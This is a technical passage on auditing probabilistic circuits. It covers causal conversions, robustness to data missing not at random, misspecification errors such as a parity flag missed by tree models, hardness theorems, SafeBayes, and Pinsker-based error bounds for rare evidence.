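Most circuits are learned from data, not built from a causal graph, and some researchers hoped that the fitted structure might reveal causes. Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, proved that the standard conversion of a sum-product network into a causal graph can't reveal them. The conversion adds a hidden cause for each part of the circuit and draws arrows from the hidden causes to the recorded variables, but none between recorded variables, so an intervention on one recorded variable never affects the others. Applied to the machine, the method would give a failure probability of 0.2075, the overall rate, whether the staff switch the cut-off on or off. Making the circuit deterministic doesn't help. Probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, a family of circuits that build the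 distribution on top of a logical formula, do slightly better, but only for interventions on extra variables that stand for parts of the formula.

This result covers particular conversions. Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, point out that nobody has proved a better conversion impossible, but they use a different method. They give a neural network the causal graph with the arrows into the intervened variable removed, and the network sets the parameters of a circuit. They train both on data from the system under various interventions. Across four small data sets with four to eight variables, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the true distribution (zero for identical distributions) was between 0.001 and 0.013, depending on which variable they intervened on. For two rival neural models it was never below 0.015. This is a good fit, but the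 method needs the causal graph as well as data from interventions, and a factory that already had such data could estimate the effect of its cut-off by counting.

In *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models*, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) use the circuit to represent only the observational distribution. The causal assumptions come from a separate graph, which shows which variables to adjust for. The calculation that gave 0.175, called backdoor adjustment, finds the failure probability at each load and averages over how common the loads are. This is easy with two loads, but 59 yes-or-no variables have about 6 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and each term requires dividing by the probability of that combination together with the chosen setting. Wang and Kwiatkowska prove that the calculation is #P-hard for smooth and decomposable circuits, even if they are also deterministic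 and satisfy a stricter form of decomposability. So a circuit can answer every conditional query exactly and still offer no efficient way to compute the effect of a decision.

The remedy is to restrict the circuit's structure further, so that once the intervened variable and the adjustment variables have values, at most one child of each sum node that involves them can be non-zero. The four-product circuit for the machine satisfies this, since load and cut-off together pick out one product. In tests on five known networks, with 1,000 sampled records each, computing time grew only about linearly with the number of adjustment variables. The average error was 0.0044 with 59 adjustment variables and 0.0382 with 202, against 0.0511 and 0.0982 for simply counting records. But with only four, in a small medical network called Asia, the error was 0.269, against 0.0143 for counting. The adjustment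 was exact in every test, so the error of 0.269 must come from a circuit that fitted the data badly. Errors in Q carry over to an exact causal formula just as they do to an exact conditional.

Chen and Zhao (2026) return to compiled graphs in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, which combines a circuit built in Darwiche's way with a neural network that reads attributes, such as the digits in a picture, from an image. When an expert corrects one attribute, the circuit works out the effect on the others. On ordinary images, the system did about as well as five other methods. On images rotated by 180 degrees, it beat the next best by 23% on a digit-adding task after one correction and by 24% on a face data set after two. They assume that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common causes. The circuit's calculation is exact, but the rule that merges it with the neural network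 is an approximation, with a weight they fixed at 0.9 for all the altered images.

It is also doubtful whether a correction is an intervention at all. An expert who corrects a misread attribute learns something about the case but changes nothing in it. In Chen and Zhao's motivating example, "knowing that a patient smokes" should raise the probability of lung cancer, and conditioning represents that kind of knowledge. The difference matters for causes of the corrected attribute. Learning that a patient has lung cancer should make smoking more likely, while an intervention that set the cancer variable would leave the probability of smoking unchanged. Their accuracy results are real, but they don't show that the interventional probabilities were the right ones to use.

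### A reading lost because it was high

Missing evidence can also mislead. A sensor on another machine gives a high reading 20% of the time. The machine fails with probability 0.5 when the reading is high and 0.05 when it is low. The sensor loses 80% of high readings, perhaps because heat disturbs it, and 10% of low ones. An auditor has a circuit that matches P exactly for readings and failures, and a case in which the reading is missing.

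The standard procedure is to marginalise: replace the inputs for the reading with 1 and evaluate. This gives

Q(failure) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

But the sensor loses a reading in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of cases, and in two thirds of those the reading was high. The probability of failure given a lost reading is

P(failure given reading lost) = 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.35

Marginalising over a reading treats it as if nobody had looked at it. The auditor has looked and found it missing, but the circuit has no variable for whether a reading is missing. Marginalising is still safe if values are missing at random, which means roughly that the chance of losing a value doesn't depend on the value itself, but here the chance does depend on it.

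The best repair is to add a yes-or-no variable that records whether the reading was lost. If past records show both which readings were lost and what happened afterwards, 35% of the cases with a lost reading will have ended in failure, and a circuit fitted to those records can return that figure directly. Often no such records exist. Villanueva Llerena, Mauá and Antonucci (2021), in *Cautious Classification with Data Missing Not at Random using Generative Random Forests*, note that people can often clean up training data and investigate its gaps, but can rarely do so for the cases that arrive later. They add that no statistical test can establish whether data are missing at random, and they give examples where they aren't, such as ratings, which people mostly give to things they strongly like or dislike.

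### Testing every way of filling the gap

Villanueva Llerena and colleagues don't try to guess why the data are missing. They ask whether a classification would survive whatever the missing values were. Let o be the observed values, u a way of filling the gaps, and y′ and y″ two rival classes. They compute

δ(y′, y″) = the minimum over all u of [Q(y′, o, u) − Q(y″, o, u)]

If δ is positive, y′ beats y″ whatever the missing values are. The method returns every class that no other class beats in this way. If it returns only one class, the classification is robust.

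In their example, a missing feature has two equally likely values. Class 1 has probability 0.7 under one value and 0.4 under the other, so marginalising gives 0.55 and picks class 1. For each value, the method subtracts the probability of class 0 from that of class 1 and multiplies by the value's probability given the observed features. This gives 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 and 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1. Because the minimum is negative, class 1 isn't robust and the method returns both classes. This is justified if, when the feature is missing, the value that favours class 0 is nine times as common as the other. The true probability of class 1 is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43, so marginalising picked the wrong class.

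Thirty missing yes-or-no values have about a billion completions, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. Villanueva Llerena and colleagues prove that deciding whether δ exceeds a given threshold is coNP-complete, even for smooth, decomposable and deterministic circuits, so no efficient method is known for the general case. They do give an exact algorithm that takes linear time on tree-shaped deterministic circuits if the class variable never helps to choose between branches that also cover other features. It works up from the inputs. At a sum node, it keeps the smallest weighted difference among the children. At a product node, it multiplies the difference from the child containing the class by the smallest possible values of the other children if that difference is positive, and by the largest if it is not. (The paper's formula has these two cases the other way round, which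 would not give the minimum.)

A decision tree converted into a circuit can meet these conditions. The paper's experiments use generative random forests, which average many such trees. Its abstract claims exactness for forests too, but several trees can be non-zero for the same input, so the average isn't deterministic and the proof doesn't cover it. An auditor should treat the test as a heuristic for forests.

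The experiments deleted values from six complete data sets, some at random and some not. They measured the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, which marginalises over the missing values, separately on the cases that the test classified as robust and on the rest.

| Data set | Robust cases | Accuracy, robust | Accuracy, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 65.6% | 0.807 | 0.679 |
| Dna | 80.0% | 0.880 | 0.511 |
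| Msnbc | 95.5% | 0.978 | 0.925 |
| Mushrooms | 98.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Netflix | 53.6% | 0.771 | 0.652 |
| Nltcs | 86.4% | 0.977 | 0.856 |

The test separates easy cases from hard ones on every data set except Mushrooms, where the classifier made no mistakes. A rule that only flagged cases with a class probability near one half would probably achieve part of this separation, since those cases are harder to classify and their classifications are easier to overturn. The tables don't include such a rule, so it is hard to tell how much the search over completions adds.

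Villanueva Llerena and colleagues also ran an experiment on real ratings of ten items, deleting half of the positive ratings from both the training and test data. Only 50.3% of the classifications were robust, with an accuracy of 0.657 against 0.493 for the rest. When they also replaced each weight in the circuit with an interval that allowed for the gaps in training (a simple credal set), the accuracies became 0.693 and 0.457. A robust classification can still be wrong about a third of the time, because the test rules out one cause of error but not the ordinary unpredictability of the outcome.

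It also applies only to the choice of class. Suppose the probability of failure at a high reading were 0.45 instead of 0.5. "No failure" would then be robust, since it is the more likely class at either reading. But an operator who stops the machine whenever the risk exceeds 0.25 would wrongly keep it running if they used the marginal answer, which is now 0.13 when the true risk is about 0.32. The useful check for this operator is to calculate the risk with the missing reading filled in both ways. This gives 0.05 and 0.45, which lie on either side of 0.25, so the decision depends on the missing reading.

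Filling the gap also assumes that the loss carries no information about failure beyond what the reading would have shown. If a machine about to fail always shakes its sensor loose, while a sound one loses 1% of its readings, the probability of failure after a loss is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.84, even if the lost reading was low. "No failure" would still pass the test as robust, and only a count of outcomes after earlier losses would reveal the mistake.

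## Finding the errors that the circuit's structure forces

In the factory examples, the circuit matched P exactly, and wrong answers came from asking the wrong question or misreading the evidence. A learned circuit rarely matches P, and no amount of data removes the misspecification error, the Q\* − P term of the total error. An auditor can often work out which answers this error affects from the graph and a few counts.

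### Where training settles

The KL divergence between P and Q is the average of ln P(x) − ln Q(x) over cases drawn from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln P(x) − Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The first sum doesn't depend on Q. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that give the training records the highest average ln Q(x), and this average approaches the second sum as the records accumulate. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood therefore picks Q\*, the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from P. Q\* is the KL projection of P onto the family. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, note that it is also commonly called the "pseudo-truth".

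Halbert White published the classic theorem on this in 1982. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) restates his result that the distance between the fitted parameters and the KL-closest ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Quadrupling the number of records therefore typically halves the distance to Q\*, but it doesn't change the distance from Q\* to P. Robert Berk had shown in 1966 that Bayesian updating also concentrates on the KL-closest members of a wrong family, under some important conditions.

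"Closest" here means having the smallest KL divergence, which is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that happens, but increases much less if Q gives probability to things that never happen. Suppose measurements cluster around −3 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster, and the family contains only single bell curves. The KL projection is the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.04. It gives a measurement a 26% probability of falling between −1 and 1, but the true probability is about 0.003%.

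### Two coins and a flag

That error is easy to spot on a graph of the data, but the next one is harder. A and B are independent fair coins, with 1 for heads, and F is a flag that 95% of the time correctly indicates whether exactly one of them is heads. P gives probability 0.2375 to each of the four combinations of A, B and F in which the flag is right, and 0.0125 to each of the four in which it is wrong.

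Every pair of these variables is independent. B is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the flag is up with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 whether A is 1 or 0. The dependence appears only among all three variables together.

Now fit a tree-structured model, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other. Such models convert easily into small circuits. One possible tree lets F depend on A and leaves B alone:

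Q(A, B, F) = Q(A) × Q(B) × Q(F given A)

The average of ln Q is the sum of three averages, one per factor, and each is highest when its factor equals the matching probability under P. Those probabilities are all 0.5, so the fitted tree gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 0.125. The other trees lead to the same distribution because no pair of variables is dependent. Given A=1 and B=0, the circuit computes the probability of F=1 as exactly 0.5, but the true probability is 0.95.

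The KL divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.2375 / 0.125) + 0.05 × ln(0.0125 / 0.125) = 0.495 nats. The total variation distance is 0.45, because four combinations have a total probability of 0.95 under P but only 0.5 under the tree.

More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. In this tree, the answer is the fraction of A=1 records in which the flag is up. With 200 records, about 100 have A=1 and the standard error is 0.05. With 20,000 records it is 0.005, and with two million it is 0.0005. A reported result of 0.500 ± 0.0005 is a very accurate estimate of the answer under Q\*, but the ± 0.0005 doesn't include the error that the tree's structure forces.

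| Check | Tree | World |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all eight combinations | 1 | 1 |
| F=1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F=1 given A=1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F=1 given B=0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A=1 and B=0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F=1 given A=1 and B=0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| F=1 given A=1 and B=1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Average ln-likelihood per record | −2.079 | −1.585 |

The tree passes every check on one or two variables. It also passes a test with the law of total probability, because all of its answers come from one distribution, and a calibration test, because the flag is up in half of the cases to which the tree gives 50%. It fails only checks that involve all three variables. The likelihood in the last row involves all three, but an auditor can't judge the tree's −2.079 without another model for comparison, because they don't know that P would achieve −1.585.

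### Finding the missing dependence and repairing it

Each weight in a fitted tree is a frequency from the records, either for one variable or for a pair that the tree links. With enough data, the tree gets those probabilities right whatever P is. Every other answer also relies on the independence assumptions in the product nodes, so the auditor can list the linked pairs and treat the answer to any question that goes beyond them as untested.

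An auditor who knows which variables to look at can test such a question with few records. Among 1,000 records, about 250 have A=1 and B=0, and the flag is up in about 237 of those. Under the tree, the expected number is 125 with a standard deviation of 8, so the observed count is 14 standard deviations above that.

Searching without knowing which variables to check is harder, because a hundred variables form 161,700 sets of three. At the usual 5% threshold, about 8,000 of these would look suspicious by chance, though a gap of 14 standard deviations would still stand out. But if the flag recorded whether three coins showed an odd number of heads, every set of three variables would also look independent, and the auditor would have to search 3.9 million sets of four.

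A better way is to train a flexible classifier to predict the flag from everything else and compare it with the circuit on held-out records. Here, a good classifier has an average log-loss (the average of −ln of the probability given to what happened) of 0.199, against 0.693 for the tree. The difference of 0.495 is the whole KL divergence, because the tree's distribution of A and B is correct and its only error is in predicting F from them.

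The auditor can also fit circuits of increasing size and measure the likelihood each assigns to unseen records. If a larger circuit predicts them clearly better than the one under audit, the smaller one was probably misspecified. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) makes a similar inference about neural networks: since larger models trained on more data keep doing better, the process that generates the data must be more complex than the models people fit. A flat curve is much weaker evidence that the family is right, because a wrong family can also stop improving. On the coin data, trees of any shape, fitted to any number of records, stay at about −2.079.

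The repair is a sum node over four products, one for each combination of A and B, each with weight 0.25. The input for F gives 0.95 in the two products where the coins differ and 0.05 in the two where they match. This circuit is smooth and decomposable, equals P exactly, and returns 0.95.

A mixture of three products wouldn't be enough. Taking how far each product's probabilities for A, B and F lie from 0.5 gives one list of deviations per variable. For every pair of variables to be independent but the three together dependent, each list must average zero over the mixture, be uncorrelated with the other two, and contain at least one nonzero entry. A mixture of three products allows at most two such lists, and three are needed.

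A circuit's structure matters as well as its size. If the flag records whether an odd number of 20 coins came up heads, a circuit with one product per combination of heads and tails needs more than a million products. A deeper circuit can process the coins one at a time and needs only about 40 sum nodes. It uses two per coin, one for an even number of heads so far and one for an odd number. But the builder has to know to use this structure, and many automatic methods won't find it. A method that decides which variables to link by testing pairs for dependence would find nothing to link in the coin data and would return the single product that fails.

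### What no tractable model can do for every distribution

The NP-hardness result that limits surrogates also applies to a circuit that must approximate the world. Leland and Choi prove it by showing that a fast procedure for turning any P into a close enough circuit could be used to decide whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution, the standard example of a hard problem.

Take a formula with m solutions, where nobody knows whether m is zero. Add a switch variable Y, and let P be uniform over the following combinations:

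- every solution of the formula, with Y=1
- the single combination in which Y=0 and all the other variables are 1

The extra combination guarantees that P exists even if the formula has no solutions. The probability of Y=1 is m/(m + 1), where m is the number of solutions. It is 0.75 for "x₁ or x₂", which has three solutions, and 0 for "x₁ and not x₁", which has none. It is never strictly between 0 and 0.5.

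Suppose a fast procedure produces a circuit Q whose total variation distance from P is less than 0.25. Then Q(Y=1) must be below 0.25 if the formula has no solutions and above 0.25 if it has any. Since Q answers marginal queries efficiently, anyone can compute Q(Y=1) and learn whether the formula has a solution.

The argument relies only on the fact that circuits can compute marginals efficiently, so it applies to every model that can do the same. Leland names several in the longer version of the paper, including sum-of-squares circuits (which square sums that may have negative weights) and determinantal point processes (which model sets of dissimilar items). A KL divergence below 1/8 guarantees a total variation distance below 1/4, so reaching it is also NP-hard.

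The theorem is a worst-case result, so it implies little about any particular set of records. The hard distributions in its proof encode logic puzzles, whereas traffic and machine failures may well have a structure that a small circuit captures, just as four products capture the flag. The theorem also concerns converting a given formula, whereas a learner starts from samples. The reduction shows that good circuits are hard to find, but they may still exist. It therefore doesn't support the longer version's conclusion that small tractable models can't approximate every distribution unless NP-hard problems are easy.

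A general argument won't settle whether a circuit is good enough, so an auditor needs evidence from the data at hand.

### The price of determinism

Leland and Choi's other main result is that determinism, which lets a circuit find the most probable combination of values, can make even an approximate circuit exponentially larger. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about hard problems.

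Their example is an n × n grid of 0-or-1 variables. A row is special if its number of ones is divisible by 3, and special columns are defined the same way. The target distribution covers the grids with an odd number of special rows, an odd number of special columns, or both. An ordinary decomposable circuit of size about n² can represent it, with a sum node joining one part that goes through the grid row by row and another that goes column by column. Each part needs little memory. The row part tracks only the count in the current row modulo 3 and whether the number of special rows so far is odd, which makes six states.

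The two parts overlap on grids that meet both conditions, which determinism forbids. A row-by-row circuit that removed the overlap would also have to remember the count in every column modulo 3, which takes about 3.5 billion states for n = 20. This is only an intuition for one way of building the circuit, but Leland and Choi prove that all deterministic, decomposable circuits for this target must grow exponentially in size with n. This holds even for approximate circuits, as long as their total variation distance from the target is below a limit just under 1/16.

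Marginal and conditional queries don't need determinism. If a deterministic circuit fits badly and nobody uses it to find the most probable combination, the auditor should ask why its builder made it deterministic.

### Exact Bayesian updating in a wrong model

Forced errors can grow with more evidence, because conditioning a circuit on observations is a form of Bayesian updating. For example, a circuit for 101 tosses of one coin might have a top node that gives equal weight to two products. Each toss lands heads with probability 0.8 in the first product and 0.2 in the second. Conditioning on the first 100 tosses changes the weights as it did in the rain circuit, and the ratio of the first weight to the second becomes 4^(heads − tails).

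Suppose the coin is fair and lands heads 55 times. The ratio is 4¹⁰, so the circuit gives the 0.8 product odds of about a million to one, and its exact probability of heads on toss 101 is 0.8. The true probability is 0.5, and the two products are equally far from it. A fair coin lands at least 55 times on one side in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses. More tosses typically make the odds more extreme. After 10,000, heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around 10⁶⁰ to one. Grünwald and van Ommen use this pair of hypotheses to introduce a failure they found in a much more ordinary model.

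Their model was linear regression, which treats a number Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus normally distributed noise of constant variance. It had up to 50 inputs, or 100 in a second version. Bayesian updating averaged over nested models that used none of the inputs, the first one, the first two and so on, with a prior that favoured small models. With the priors used, the updated distribution had a closed form, so there was no error from approximating it by sampling.

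In the control experiment, the model was right. Y was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/40. In the second experiment, a coin toss for each record decided whether every input and Y were exactly zero or Y followed the same formula with a noise variance of 1/20. The best member of the family is the same in both experiments, with the true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40. In the second experiment, the model is wrong only in assuming that the noise variance is the same for every record.

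Bayesian updating did very well with the right model, but with the wrong one its squared error averaged about 0.075 over roughly the first 100 records. That is about three times the error of the best member (0.025) and worse than always predicting zero (0.045). The updated model was also overconfident about its accuracy and favoured formulas with far too many inputs. It recovered eventually, but much later with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with unlimited inputs, but note that the experiments don't prove this.

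The harmless-looking zero records caused the problem. No single member of the family can have little noise at zero and more elsewhere, but a mixture of many members can, because their disagreement about the coefficients spreads the predictions except when all inputs are zero. The mixture therefore had a better log-score than the best single member, and this shifted the updating towards complicated formulas that predict Y badly. Berk's result doesn't rule this out, because theorems of that kind need stricter conditions when the model is wrong.

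Grünwald and van Ommen's repair weakens the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before updating. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, with η = 0 the data have no effect, and with η = 0.4 a hundred records count for about as much as forty. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of values, predicts each record from the ones before it, and keeps the η with the smallest total loss. It uses the average loss of the individual members instead of the loss of their averaged prediction, so a mixture does not score better for being unlike all of its parts. In one example it chose η of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian method failed because that method favors the same mixtures.

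Grünwald and van Ommen call their test data "evilly chosen" and say that it still needs to be found out how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy records were close to zero rather than exactly zero. They also argue that the failure can't occur if every mixture of members of the family is itself a member. A circuit with fixed components and free weights at the top node has this property. The two-product coin circuit has it too if its weights can take any value and are learned from many separate runs of tosses, because the weights then describe a population of coins. Most circuits have adjustable components as well, so they lack the property.

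### Intervals around the wrong answer

If a developer attaches a Bayesian interval to a parameter fitted in a misspecified model, the interval's width is generally wrong even when its centre is in the right place. Frazier and colleagues explain that the spread of the updated distribution depends on how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, while the estimate's actual variation across data sets also depends on how much the slope of the likelihood varies. The spread and the variation agree in general only when the model is right.

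They simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 records each. The noise grew with the size of the first input, but the model assumed it was constant. The 95% intervals from exact Bayesian updating contained the true first coefficient only 68.6% of the time. They report coverage close to 95% for their alternative, the Q-posterior, which uses the measured variability of the slope in the updating.

Ordinary Bayes also fell short in the control runs, where the model was supposed to be right, with coverage of 84% to 85%. If the spread in the paper's formula is a standard deviation, the noise variance in those runs was 2, but the reported interval width matches a variance of 1. That mismatch alone would reduce coverage to about 83%. So the control was probably misspecified too, and the same mismatch may partly explain the 68.6%.

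Even a perfect interval of this kind is an interval for the KL-closest parameter. In the regression, that parameter happens to be the true coefficient. In the coin example, it is the tree's 0.5, so a correct 95% interval would narrow around 0.5 as records accumulate and never reach 0.95.

### Exact inference in a simple model or approximate inference in a rich one

The hardness theorem covers only models with efficient marginals. One can avoid it by using a richer model and estimating the answers. As the rain example showed, this can be worthwhile if the richer model is close enough to P.

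Suppose a neural network M has learned that the flag is up with probability 0.9 when the coins differ and 0.1 when they match. With 1,000 records drawn from M, the estimated probability that the flag is up when A=1 and B=0 is 0.9, with a standard error of 0.019. This is much closer to the true 0.95 than the tree's exact answer of 0.5.

If the evidence is the values of 20 fair coins, only about one draw in a million matches it, while a circuit still answers in one pass. Some rich models can also answer some questions without drawing samples. For example, a language model directly gives the probability of the next word after any text. It has no such shortcut when the evidence includes later words, which is why Ctrl-G needed a surrogate.

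In *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2008), Lowd and Domingos argued for the simpler model because people usually learn models without considering how much computation inference will take, so a good model may predict badly when its answers have to be approximated. Their method penalised a circuit for its number of edges, and they reported more accurate predictions than those of a standard Bayesian network learner. The comparison shows that approximation can reduce accuracy more than a restricted structure does, but it covered only the graphical models of 2008, so an auditor can't use it to judge how a circuit compares with a modern neural network.

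Approximate inference can also save a lot of time with little loss of accuracy. *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2021) describes a simulation by Braun and McAuliffe in which 25,000 customers each chose 25 times among 12 products. A method that replaced the Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution took one to six hours, depending on how much the customers' tastes varied, while the standard sampling method took two days. The two were almost equally close to the true choice probabilities. This is good evidence about typical predictions, since the test concerned an average customer and a typical product. Approximations are more likely to fail for unusual customers, whom the simulation didn't test.

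Martin and colleagues also use "exact" in a looser sense that an auditor may see in a model's documentation. In their field, it describes sampling methods whose error shrinks towards zero as the number of draws grows, but they warn that the error can matter even after a very large number of draws.

When the circuit and a rival both give likelihoods, the auditor can measure part of the structural error directly. On unseen records,

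average ln M − average ln Q ≈ KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖M)

KL divergence is never negative, so, apart from sampling error, the gap is a lower bound on KL(P‖Q), the circuit's divergence from the world. This holds however inaccurate the rival is. The network with 0.9 and 0.1 scores −1.602 per record and the tree scores −2.079, so the tree's divergence is at least 0.478 nats, and the true figure is 0.495. A rival that gives only a lower bound on its likelihood also works, because using the bound can only make the measured gap smaller.

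Researchers usually compare image models in bits per dimension, which makes gaps look small. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is about 307 bits, or 213 nats, per image. A circuit that scores that much worse than a neural network is far from P over whole images. It may still be right about single pixels or pairs of pixels, as the tree is about every pair of coins.

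A better likelihood also doesn't guarantee better answers to a particular question. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the mixture with the better log-score made worse predictions of Y. If one question matters most, the auditor should compare the circuit with a classifier trained for that question, using unseen records in which the evidence holds. If the evidence occurs only once in a million records, there may be no such records to test on, and the auditor has to work out how large the error could be instead.

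## Bounding the error of a single answer

Even if no unseen records match the evidence, an auditor who knows how far Q is from P overall can bound the error of a single answer. The bound follows from two short inequalities. It is useful when the evidence is common but almost useless when it is rare, and it depends on a number that the auditor usually can't measure.

### From a KL divergence to a limit on the error

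For discrete variables, the total variation distance is also half the sum of the gaps on single combinations:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum covers every complete combination x of values. It equals the largest gap on any one event because that event consists of all the combinations that are more probable under P than under Q, and the excess there equals the shortfall everywhere else. Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to the KL divergence:

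TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is therefore at most √0.01 = 0.1. For the two coins and the flag, the divergence is 0.495, so the bound is 0.497, and the actual distance is 0.45.

By definition, no unconditional probability can be off by more than the total variation distance. Leland proves that the same limit holds for the probability of the most likely combination of values, although the combination itself may differ between P and Q.

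Conditional answers need one more step. Let a be the true probability of A given E, and let d₁ and d₀ be the gaps P − Q for the events "A and E" and "E without A". Writing out the terms and cancelling those that contain P(E) gives

Q(E) × [a − Q(A given E)] = (1 − a) × d₁ + a × (−d₀)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of d₁ and −d₀. Neither can be larger in size than the total variation distance, because each is a gap on a single event, so their average can't be either. Dividing by Q(E) gives the limit:

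|P(A given E) − Q(A given E)| ≤ TV(P, Q) / Q(E)

The circuit computes the denominator exactly, so all the uncertainty is in the numerator.

One can get a tighter limit by applying Pinsker's inequality only to the cases in which E holds. The KL divergence is a sum of three non-negative parts: one for whether E happens, one for what happens when it does, and one for what happens when it doesn't. The second part is P(E) times the divergence between the two conditional distributions, so that divergence is at most KL / P(E), and the error is at most √(KL / (2 × P(E))). This version needs P(E), which the auditor has to estimate from records. With a KL divergence of 0.02 and evidence about equally probable under P and Q, the limits are:

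| Probability of the evidence | Limit from TV / Q(E) | Limit from KL / P(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconditional) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | none | none |

"None" means that the formula gives 1 or more, and no probability can be off by more than 1 anyway.

To keep the error of the answer in the last row within 0.05, the auditor needs a total variation distance of at most 0.0005, because the bound divides by Q(E). Guaranteeing that through Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence of at most 2 × 0.0005² = 0.0000005 nats. The tighter limit allows about 0.00005 nats. Both are very small for a model of many variables. The gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two image models came to 213 nats per image, about four million times the larger limit.

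### Rare evidence and rare events

This matters most in safety work, where an auditor typically asks about a dangerous outcome or about what happens after an unusual warning. Suppose an alarm pattern occurs 1% of the time under both P and Q. A failure follows it 90% of the time under P but only 10% of the time under Q, and the two distributions agree on everything else. The total variation distance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and the KL divergence is 0.0176 nats. Q is an excellent model by either measure, but its probability of failure after the alarm is wrong by 0.8. Leland proves that the total variation distance, however small, doesn't by itself limit the error of conditional answers. The proof, like this example, moves probability between two outcomes within rare evidence.

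Maximum-likelihood training does little to prevent such errors. Correcting the alarm pattern would raise the average score per record by only 0.0176 nats, and a slightly better fit to a common pattern can easily raise it more.

Tresp, Haft and Hofmann (2013), in *Mixture Approximations to Bayesian Networks*, measured the effect on a small, fully known model of a chest clinic, with eight yes-or-no variables such as smoking, tuberculosis and a positive X-ray. They approximated this model with mixtures of four products, which are circuits of the same shape as the rain circuit. They fitted one mixture by minimising the KL divergence, one by minimising the squared error of the probabilities, and one by minimising a squared error weighted by each combination's probability. The table gives each mixture's probability of tuberculosis for a smoker with breathing difficulties, and for a patient who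 has visited Asia and has a positive X-ray. The second kind of patient has a probability of only 0.15% in the clinic model.

| Fitted by | KL divergence | Smoker, breathing difficulties | Asia, positive X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0021 | 0.017 | 0.325 |
| Squared error | 0.0055 | 0.017 | 0.266 |
| Weighted squared error | 0.1090 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Exact answer | 0 | 0.018 | 0.338 |

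All three mixtures do well on the common evidence. On the rare evidence, the worst one gives a tuberculosis risk of under 1% when the risk is about one in three. The best mixture has a component for tuberculosis patients with a weight of only 1%, and conditioning on the rare evidence raises that weight to 32%. If the fitted mixture has no component for such a small group, conditioning can't recover the group.

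The same experiment shows that an answer can be accurate even when the limit on its error is too loose to be useful. For the best mixture, the tighter formula allows an error of up to 0.84, but the actual error was 0.013. The limits describe the worst Q at a given distance, and a fitted circuit may be much better.

Errors in unconditional answers can also be serious when the event is rare. If the total variation distance is 0.1 and the circuit gives an accident a probability of 0.001, the true probability could be anything up to 0.101. Leland's Proposition 3.2 shows that even a tiny distance allows an arbitrarily large relative error. The construction divides the probability of each outcome in an event A, where P(A) = δ, by K and scales up the rest so that the total is still 1. The total variation distance is then δ × (1 − 1/K), which is less than δ, but the probability of A is wrong by a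 factor of K.

For example, suppose the accident has a probability of one in a thousand and K is 1,000. Under Q, its probability is then one in a million. The total variation distance is just under 0.001 and the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. An operator who relies on Q and tolerates a risk of one in 100,000 would go ahead, although the true risk is a hundred times what they tolerate.

### Why a held-out score does not give the KL divergence

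To use either limit, the auditor needs an upper limit on the distance between P and Q. The usual measure of fit is the average ln Q(x) on held-out records, meaning records that nobody used in training. With enough records, this approaches

average ln Q(x) = −H(P) − KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of P, the average of −ln P(x), which measures how unpredictable the world is. The auditor sees only the sum of the two terms. In the coin example, the tree scores −2.079 against a best possible −1.585. If the flag were instead a third fair coin, independent of the others, the tree would equal P exactly and still score −2.079, because the entropy of three fair coins is ln 8 = 2.079. The same score can therefore come from a perfect model or from one that is wrong by 0.45 on the flag.

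Comparing the circuit with a rival model gives only a lower limit on the KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality needs an upper one. If the best rival scores 0.001 nats better, the divergence is at least 0.001 nats, but it could still be 0.5 if both models omit the same dependence.

An auditor could try to estimate the entropy from the records and subtract it. This is easy with three coins, because there are only eight combinations to count. But Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017) note in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* that the number of samples needed grows like n / ln n, where n is the number of possible combinations. A hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, so estimating their entropy would take roughly 10²⁸ samples.

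### The cost of testing the whole distribution

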